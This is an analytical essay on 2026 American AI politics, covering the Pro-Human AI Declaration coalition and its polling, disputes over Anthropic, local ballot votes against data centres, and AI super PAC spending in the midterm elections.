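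The institute published the result on 4 March. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) counts 33 principles, while Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. The extra one probably comes from a draft that listed the principle on companies' honesty twice.

The unions that signed included the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed the text as organisations, while Walter Kim, who runs the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual. An organisation's signature matters more than an individual leader's because the organisation can be expected to contribute staff, money and lobbyists. The list of endorsers includes a photography business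 and a tutoring company, and several names appear twice, so its length is a poor measure of support.

The coalition depends heavily on the Future of Life Institute, which chose the guests, hosted the conference, wrote the preamble and ran the poll. Its staff include a labour organiser and a faith liaison, and at least 15 of the individual endorsers work for it. Others also helped shape the text. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, missed the conference but took part in the drafting, and found that the institute's views resembled her union's guidelines on AI in schools. Earth Day's local groups could manage without a national office within months, but it isn't clear that the Declaration's endorsers could manage without the institute.

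### What the principles cover, and what they leave out

The five headings of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cover human control of AI, concentrated power, relationships and childhood, individual liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. The first includes the Statement's prohibition with one small change. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, rather than that it "will" be. This condition is weaker because a company in a hurry might not use a safe method even if one existed.

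Other principles would require companies to test chatbots' effects on mental health before release, much as drug makers test medicines. AI systems could not have legal personhood, and companies could not design them to improve themselves autonomously. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children, would face criminal penalties.

The principles don't mention data centres' use of electricity and water, discrimination by algorithms, or an agreement with China, all of which might have divided the endorsers. Democrats worry much more than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment, and the Trump administration attacked Colorado's law against discrimination by AI. The institute hasn't explained these omissions, but they must have made it easier for progressives and Bannon to sign the same text.

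The institute polled 1,004 likely voters about the principles on 19 and 20 February, after the conference. The table gives some of the results from Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Respondents chose between opposing statements in the first four rows and said whether they agreed with a statement in the last.

| Position | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge of AI, with clear limits and accountable companies | 80% | 10% | 10% |
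| Protect children and relationships from AI that encourages attachment | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Hold AI companies responsible for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe | 69% | 9% | 22% |

Support for the first position was 89% among Kamala Harris's voters and 73% among Trump's. But the question set a long list of protections against fast development with few rules, so anyone who wanted both rapid progress and safer chatbots for children had no option that matched their view. To improve data quality, the pollster adjusted respondents' weights based on how they did on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians. It reported a margin of error of 4.7 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 435 people would have.

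The prohibition on superintelligence had the lowest agreement of the roughly 20 individual principles in the institute's summary, though the next lowest was only 2 points higher. By comparison, 85% agreed that humans should be able to override AI systems. Few people opposed the prohibition, but more than a fifth took neither side, so opponents would have many voters to try to persuade.

### What the signatories have done since

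So far the most visible action has come from the Future of Life Institute. It planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements for its Protect What's Human campaign, which began in February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March it announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had told Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Both efforts are the work of one organisation, and neither restricts superintelligence.

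The alliance that won the 99–1 vote on state AI laws formed before either document existed. The institute is also a charity that can't endorse candidates, so other groups have done the election spending. Humans First, which endorsed the Declaration, comes closer to joint organising. It employs Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, and Alex McCoy, whose job is to build support on the left.

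### One demand or many?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a coalition with one demand. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, they reject calls to also oppose AI art or robotic weapons. They argue that people who like AI art or support drone warfare have as much reason as anyone to fear extinction, and that a longer list of demands would drive some of them away. Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who care about other AI issues to campaign on them separately.

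They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union regarded each other as a terrible threat but still cooperated to avoid nuclear war. The comparison supports their view that enemies can share a single goal. But those governments already had the power to act and an urgent reason to use it, whereas campaigners against superintelligence first have to win over groups whose members are mostly worried about something else.

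*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates lose credibility by taking up other causes. Its example is an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to doubt the asteroid, because someone who truly expected it to hit would not be thinking about zoning. This is good advice for a spokesperson on extinction, but it applies less well to a coalition, since nobody expects a teachers' union to care about only one issue.

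A union that joins a campaign with a single demand supports a cause its members rank low and gets nothing on jobs or schools in return. A combined platform gives it something on those issues to show its members. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could press alone for child safety, but that lawmakers would feel more pressure from several unions, religious groups and allies in the other party. McCoy told Transformer that organisers should put the people most affected by a problem at the centre because they "are going to fight the hardest".

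The drawback is that each member has to accept the others' demands. A business owner who fears superintelligence but opposes criminal penalties for executives could sign the Statement but might well refuse the Declaration. People who mainly fear extinction also risk having their demand dropped in bargaining, because Congress could satisfy many of the endorsers with a law on chatbots and children. Leicht has the same fear about any popular movement. The usual reply is that the public ranks extinction so low that people worried about it may need allies to get it discussed at all.

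The two sides are closer in practice than their arguments suggest. The conference website lists Soares as a participant, and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, endorsed the Declaration. For people who fear superintelligence, the Declaration's biggest achievement is that large unions with no history of campaigning on extinction have endorsed a prohibition. If a bill protected children but left superintelligence alone, the unions would have to decide whether to hold out for more, and their decision would show how much their endorsements mean.

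### Cheap signatures and vague words

Signing a declaration is easy, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. Weingarten answers that pressure on a government has to "start with a statement of principles". The Future of Life Institute says the Statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. A public list shows that others share the fear and that everyone else can see they do. This can work even if signing is easy, but the list doesn't show how much the signatories would give up for the cause.

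The Statement's demand doesn't define "superintelligence", and the institute's explanations of the word differ. The press release describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the website refers to AI that does so on "essentially all" of them. A system that outperformed everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks would count under the first definition but not the second. A law would have to settle this with a test that companies could apply before training a model. The signatories could reasonably leave that to legislators, but some might find that they had imagined different prohibitions.

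Allies may also want incompatible remedies. The Declaration opposes AI monopolies, but it also requires independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems, and the largest companies can best afford such reviews. "Shared prosperity" might mean higher taxes to a progressive and better-paid work to a conservative. Transformer describes little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities that oppose data centres and researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. Javorsky said that people in New Orleans kept telling her they would lose the chance to argue about everything else if they got AI wrong. Groups that share this concern have a good reason to work together, but they may still disagree about which bill to support.

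### The objection from AI ethics

Many researchers in AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and exploitation, reject the focus on extinction altogether. In March 2023, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues with whom she had written a well-known critique of language models responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They objected that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Transformer quotes a similar complaint from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that AI safety often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that fall mostly on marginalised people.

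Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive group, replies that everyone worried about AI is on the same side and that the quarrel is "counterproductive for both sides". Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms. The Declaration addresses some of the ethics researchers' concerns in its principles on liability, privacy and monopolies, and Meredith Whittaker, a longtime critic of large technology companies, signed it. But it leaves out discrimination, a central subject in AI ethics. Ethics researchers therefore have some reason to fear that a coalition with conservatives would set their concerns aside.

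### Lost benefits, and China

Opponents of a prohibition say it would delay great benefits. Two of the Statement's signatories, Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, call superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because more limited AI tools could cure diseases and solve practical problems, but they can't know that those tools would be enough. Bengio more carefully acknowledged that systems more capable than most people "could unlock solutions to major global challenges". If superintelligence could cure diseases that lesser tools can't, people would die during the delay. The signatories' best argument is that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how likely catastrophe is, and the Statement sets no time limit.

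President Trump and others argue that slowing down would hand China the lead. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze answered a similar fear about the Soviet Union by calling for a "mutual" freeze, but neither AI document makes its prohibition conditional on other countries accepting the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares do want governments to deal with superintelligence internationally. They can also reply that if nobody can control such a system, it would be a disaster for whichever country built it first. That won't persuade someone who thinks the United States could control it, and even people who accept the argument would want proof that China had stopped too.

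### Pope Leo XIV on AI

Pope Leo XIV is the most prominent religious leader to take up the subject. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is a formal letter on Church teaching about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It came out in May 2026, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). In October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The Declaration's endorsers also oppose legal personhood for AI.

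The Pope added that many ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. This is a fair criticism of any campaign that stops at a list of principles. He can also use parishes and schools, which no AI campaign funds, to reach Catholics who have never heard of the Future of Life Institute, though they may not agree with him about AI or vote on the issue.

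### The November statement on Anthropic

In November 2026 many safety advocates turned against Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

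Soares and Tegmark signed, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). People who think Anthropic's proposed rules are too weak can support the complaint about regulation, and so can people who suspect the company of wanting rules that shut out rivals. The statement's only request is that readers reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a different version, presumably an earlier draft, that also called for curbs on Anthropic's political influence.

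Anthropic says it is trying to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety too (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September the company defended its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

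That openness answers the charge of deceit better than the charge of recklessness. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that pauses alone may lose customers without stopping its rivals, so competition on safety can't be relied on to make anyone pause. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for a law that would also bind its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

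Campaigners could lose a wealthy ally with influence in Congress because of the dispute, though distance from Anthropic may help them appeal to people who distrust every AI company. On 19 November more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Verdon and the other accelerationists who had signed the statement would presumably oppose such a ban.

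## Data centres, campaign money and the 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one of the results went against the industry. Democrats won control of Congress in the same elections, after rival groups with AI industry backers had spent more than $70 million on candidates. Supporters of AI regulation claimed both results as victories. The local votes are good evidence that people don't want data centres near them. The congressional results are harder to interpret, because Republicans did badly in most of the country regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

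### Why people object to data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers, and AI companies use the largest ones to train and run their models. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reports that five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026. These data centres need huge plots of land, so companies have started building them in farming areas.

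Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of adults opposed building a data centre in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Barely a quarter were in favour. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant when Gallup asked a similarly worded question, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Majorities of both parties opposed data centres, though Democrats felt more strongly.

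When Gallup asked people for their reasons in April, half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, lost land or other changes to local life, and a similar share worried about costs such as higher utility bills. Objections to AI itself made up most of the rest, so they can't have been common.

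Secrecy comes up often in Ohio, where much of the opposition began, though it isn't among those reasons. Residents of Adams County told WYSU (2026) that local officials had refused to discuss a project because of non-disclosure agreements, while strangers were already surveying the site. Danielle Kinhalt, one of the residents, said that "no one would give us any answers". This left people who might have accepted a data centre on good terms unable to find out the terms.

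Opinion may be less settled than Gallup's figure suggests. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported in June that few people said they knew a lot about data centres. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition 14 points below Gallup's figure. Because Gallup and Rasmussen ran different polls, the gap doesn't prove that opposition fell, but both found a majority opposed.

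### Farmers, environmentalists and candidates

Data centres have brought together conservative farmers and left-leaning environmental groups, who may disagree about climate change but both worry about water and farmland. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter. Levy describes how the Center for Biological Diversity challenged the state's permits for the project's wells. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family who was running for the county commission as a Republican, was concerned about farmers' water rights.

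Politicians soon followed. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) describes two who wanted limits: Abdul El-Sayed, a left-wing Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, and Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor called a Democratic rival "data center David Crowley", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. A Republican in Wyoming won a House primary after calling for a federal ban. In Michigan's August Democratic and Republican primaries, at least 14 opponents of data centres beat supporters, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

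Opposition to data centres did not always win votes. In Utah, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a planned data centre called Stratos a central issue in her Republican primary against Representative Blake Moore. Moore declined to oppose the project, talked about national security and local control of water, and won (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new large data centres in July. Maine's legislature also approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In most other states, opponents had to fight data centres one town at a time.

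### One Ohio town, from petition to vote

The property developer Thor Equities proposed a data centre in Urbana, Ohio, called the Urbana Technology Hub, and said it would bring the city $3 million a year in tax. WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026) reports that the city council responded to the plan by changing the zoning rules and pausing data centre construction for 12 months. Thor, which said it had already spent more than $19 million, sued to have its proposal considered.

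Nicole Nawman, who lived half a mile from the site, wanted a more lasting restriction than a temporary pause that the council could reverse. On 7 July 2026 she began a petition to amend the city's charter to prohibit "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind. Only another public vote could reverse the amendment. She needed signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last municipal election, and handed in her petition a week later.

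The same day, another resident, James Cropper, started a petition to recall the mayor, which required 15%. Cropper said that officials had worked with Thor for a year and a half and that residents felt lied to. A volunteer, Grace Coleman, talked about protecting farmland. None of the residents WYSO quoted mentioned what AI might do.

Urbana's voters approved the ban in November, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The vote did not necessarily stop the project. Nawman herself had been unsure how the amendment would affect Thor's existing proposal, and the company's lawsuits concerned that kind of obstacle.

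Ohio's constitution helped campaigners like Nawman because it requires a city to hold a vote on a charter amendment if enough residents sign a valid petition. 1808Delaware (2026) reports that all six members of Sunbury's council voted to put a ban on the ballot, without taking a position on it. Trenton's council refused to do the same because it thought the petition had too few signatures. The state's Supreme Court then ordered the council to put the amendment on the ballot, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

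Nawman was also a county organiser for ConserveOhio, which wants a statewide ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The group needed so many signatures that it was aiming for the 2027 ballot. According to Matter News, the group's volunteers came up with the idea of running local petitions in the meantime. The petitions gave them something they could win within months and kept people involved in the slower statewide campaign.

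Meta plans to build a data centre that could use up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, a city of 20,000. One protest there drew about three dozen people to city hall, according to WHIO's *‘We’ve been ignored;’ Community gathers for another protest against data center plans*, but Piqua's city charter lets 1,250 registered voters force a recall election. In November, residents removed three city commissioners and banned data centres (Ali, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*, 2026). A month later, people in nearby Union were collecting signatures to recall their own city's leaders over a data centre (WHIO, *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center*, 2026).

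### What the 41 votes decided

Ohio held 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois seven. Trapnell shows that they ranged from outright bans to expressions of opinion:

| Place | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | To ban data centres |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | To ban those that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Seven communities in Illinois | To support limits or reject new data centres, in some cases through advisory votes |
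| One community in Nevada | To reject a proposal to allow data centres in a valley |
| One community in Wisconsin | To require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Not to require extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centres |

The industry won only in Harwood, where the measure also covered other industrial projects. Many of the other measures bound the officials who make the decision, unlike the nuclear freeze votes of 1982.

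The country is more divided over data centres than opponents' record of 40 wins in 41 votes suggests. If 71% of voters in every town opposed data centres, the share in Gallup's national poll, opponents would win every vote even though 29% of people disagreed with them. The towns that voted also weren't a random sample. In Ohio, residents had to care enough to organise a petition, and they were most likely to do so where a developer had already made a proposal. Still, opponents won in many different places, and their wins are better evidence than a poll because the votes had consequences.

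The larger effect may come from the states. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium, defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, where developers are building some of the biggest sites. One of them, Nexus Hubbard, is a 6,400-megawatt complex meant mostly for Anthropic, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US data centre capacity.

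### The case for data centres

Supporters argue that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue to places that need both. Among people who told Gallup they would welcome a data centre, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% tax revenue. President Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one. His administration also thinks the United States needs data centres to stay ahead of China in AI.

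Building trades unions are among the industry's most useful allies. Their national leaders say membership is growing faster than ever, and Levy reports that union members often answer residents' complaints at town meetings, which company executives rarely do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that this has divided Democrats because the party depends on both unions and people angry about their electricity bills.

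Better terms could also answer some of the objections. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have signed a pledge, promoted by Trump, to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their data centres need so that other customers don't have to. If they keep that promise, the argument about electricity bills will be much weaker. A town that refuses a data centre may also lose it, and the tax revenue, to another town.

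But the benefits and drawbacks fall on different people. Construction workers may leave when a building is finished, while the neighbours live with the noise for decades. National arguments about China give a resident of Urbana no reason to accept a site half a mile away. And a pledge about electricity doesn't help someone whose main complaint is that the mayor kept the project secret. The strongest local case for a data centre would be an open offer that residents could negotiate or refuse, and residents of several Ohio towns felt they never got one.

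### Violence in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. The Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home came a few days later. Local opponents of the Indianapolis project condemned the shooting, and PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman.

Two incidents are weak evidence about a movement that was collecting signatures and attending council meetings across the country, but they matter to anyone who hopes to build a coalition. Churches, unions and elected Republicans can easily abandon a cause they come to associate with violence, and a movement of many small groups has no central body that can expel anyone. Officials who fear for their safety may also become more secretive, and secrecy was one of the residents' complaints.

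### Two networks, and two groups that attack them

While residents fought over land and water, people in the AI industry spent money on congressional elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

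The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) notes that Anthropic has told the nonprofit not to spend its money on elections. A gift with that condition can still help in an election, because it pays for work that the organisation would otherwise have to fund from elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

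Two smaller groups tried to make the industry's support a liability. Guardrails Alliance has received money from AI company employees and from the American Federation of Teachers, which had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Tomorrow Together is led by Democratic operatives. Gage says both groups see the problem as who controls AI, more than the technology itself. Their aim therefore differs from that of Public First, which worries about catastrophe and wants support in both parties.

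By August, researchers had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups for federal and state candidates, and most did not discuss AI, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). A group that wants a friendly member of Congress can advertise on whatever issue will get that person elected. Voters could easily have missed the argument about AI, so it is hard to treat the election results as a public decision about it.

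### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The networks' biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. An early advertisement against him claimed that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. He came second to Micah Lasher.

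Leading the Future opposed a legislator who had regulated AI, as a warning to others, and he lost. Whatever the reasons for his defeat, it could discourage other legislators from regulating AI. But the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, so the industry gained very little on AI policy from his defeat.

Nathan Calvin of Encode drew the opposite lesson. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noted that Leading the Future had not celebrated. The attacks probably made Bores famous, but the $15 million spent on his side, which Calvin's account leaves out, could explain his rise just as well. Because both sides spent heavily at the same time, a single race can't show which side's spending changed votes.

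Elsewhere, both networks did well in the primaries. CNBC counted 25 wins and one loss among the candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These records mostly reflect skill at picking favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same practice among cryptocurrency super PACs, which spread small sums across races their candidates were sure to win. The super PACs gain grateful members of Congress and a success rate that may frighten others.

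### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million. They mostly measure different things.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Federal election spending by AI-focused super PACs, as recorded on 6 November | Gage |
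| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $140 million | The size of Leading the Future's network in August | Arizona Capitol Times |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

White attributes $170 million of the largest figure to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI, almost exactly Stan's total. The remaining gap between $72.3 million and $79 million probably reflects differences in which groups count as AI groups and how recent the records are. In the South Carolina Senate race alone, Gage found $3.2 million of Leading the Future's spending in official records and $4.8 million in press reports.

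The $140 million is the amount a network had, not the amount it spent on candidates for Congress. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the election, and it and its allies account for only $27.9 million of the federal spending in Gage's total. Spending on state races, staff and other advertising could explain some of the gap, and the $140 million may include pledges not yet paid.

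The same records upset the simple story of industry money against the public. Groups that favour stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million, well over half of the total, and much of their support came from people at AI companies. A single race also accounts for a surprising share of the money. Sledge puts the two networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent in the primaries. (Stan's figures for the same race add up to about $23 million, perhaps because they include allied groups.)

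### Who won in November

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. A few days before the election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Sledge takes this as a sign that they had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Among candidates in close general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The table includes the wins and losses that Gage names, and leaves out the many candidates Leading the Future backed in safe seats. The Alliance for a Better Future is a smaller pro-AI group that supports Republicans.

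| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

Public First's candidates did better than the industry's, but the advantage disappears after accounting for party. All five Democrats in the table won, and ten of the eleven Republicans lost. The one Republican winner, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, was running against an independent. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 15 of the 16 candidates, compared with 11 for guessing that only those Public First supported would win.

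In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican whom Public First had backed.

Two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked industry-backed candidates. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance five, and all of them lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the Democratic wave could explain their defeats. It can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, but one race is too few to show that the attacks worked.

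Data centres are a more promising explanation for some results, especially in Ohio. Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers", and won. But Democrats also won the governorship there against Ramaswamy, a Republican who had promised a moratorium of his own. In Texas, Abbott told regulators in September to stop issuing permits for data centres, but still lost. Either voters didn't believe these late changes of position or they had other reasons to vote for Democrats.

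A fairer test would compare each candidate with others from the same party in similar districts. If Democrats who campaigned on AI gained two points more than Democrats who didn't, that would be reasonable evidence that the issue helped, unless they chose it because their districts were already hostile to AI.

### Did AI decide anyone's vote?

Stanciuc reports that 56% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in a New York Times/Siena poll in October, less than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres when asked to name the most important issue in their own words. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *Was this the AI election?* (2026) that this put the subject joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%.

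Both figures can be right, because a voter can call five or six issues major factors but name only one as the most important. The exit poll also prompted voters by naming the subject, and it asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about a data centre being built nearby would count towards the 56%. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more people said corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war were important to their vote.

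The lower figure limits how much AI could have changed by itself. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if 0.5% of voters switched because of AI, all in the same direction, the margin would move by one percentage point. That can decide a very close race but can't produce a gain of more than 40 seats. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics depends on assembling small groups of intense voters, as campaigners on guns and abortion have done. This is a sensible strategy, but those groups took years to organise, and most people who disliked AI in 2026 had other priorities.

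AI may also have mattered indirectly. Hashim and colleagues argue that it added to people's worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. The Democrats' House campaign committee evidently agreed, because its guidance for almost half of the key races mentioned AI or data centres. Much of this guidance attacked Republicans over tax breaks for developers. An advertisement in Montana instead featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that AI might cause human extinction.

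Newton (2026) says in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Democrats now have a mandate to restrain both data centres and the leading AI companies. The election gave them the opportunity, but a mandate is harder to establish when so many voters were thinking about petrol prices and the war. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party's new members to disagree about what to do because very different kinds of Democrats won.

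### From data centres to superintelligence

People who fear superintelligence have a reason to welcome opposition to data centres. Companies need enormous amounts of computing power to train advanced AI, so delays in building data centres could slow them down, whether or not opponents such as the residents of Urbana believe AI could cause human extinction.

But this effect may not last. Developers can move to friendlier states or other countries, or meet the conditions that residents set. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium in Texas would end once the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. None of those laws would require a company to test a model or show that it could control one. The Piqua petition *Save Piqua! Stop the data center* said it was "not against progress" and called for less invasive alternatives. A cleaner and quieter data centre somewhere else might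 satisfy the petitioners completely.

For opponents of data centres to support limits on advanced AI, they would have to change what they want, or at least lend their organisation to a second cause. The evidence for this is thin. The opponents Gallup surveyed mostly talked about water, energy and local life, and Republicans who voted to ban data centres did not save the Republican candidates whom Public First supported. A campaign that ties superintelligence to data centres would also gain angry residents but make it harder to recruit construction unions, which might have accepted limits on AI that did not reduce their members' work.

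On the other hand, thousands of people have learned how to run a petition through these fights, and many of them have gained their first reason to distrust AI companies. The comparison with nuclear plants also suggests that people's dislike of data centres goes beyond the usual objections to a big building nearby. Some of that extra hostility could be about AI, even if few people mention it when asked why.

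A poll that asked the same people about data centres and superintelligence would be a start, but it couldn't show whether one opinion influences the other. Democrats are more hostile to data centres and more worried about AI, so the two opinions would be correlated anyway. Researchers would need to follow people over time, comparing towns that had a fight over a data centre with similar towns that didn't. If support for limits on advanced AI rose by 8 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, the fights would account for about 3 points. Researchers would have to choose the towns carefully, since developers and petitioners don't pick places at random.

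An experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers could take opponents of data centres and randomly tell half of them that companies use these buildings to train systems that might escape human control, then ask everyone about a specific limit on training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 95% confidence level, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people.

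It would also be worth asking opponents of data centres whether they would accept one that used no local water, made no noise and didn't raise anyone's bills. Those who still said no would be the most likely recruits for a campaign about AI itself.

The local groups' next actions would be more convincing evidence of a broad coalition than any survey. ConserveOhio has to keep its volunteers together until the 2027 ballot. If groups like it asked their members of Congress for independent tests of advanced models, and their supporters turned out for that as they did for the charter petitions, opposition to data centres would have grown into a wider campaign on AI risk.
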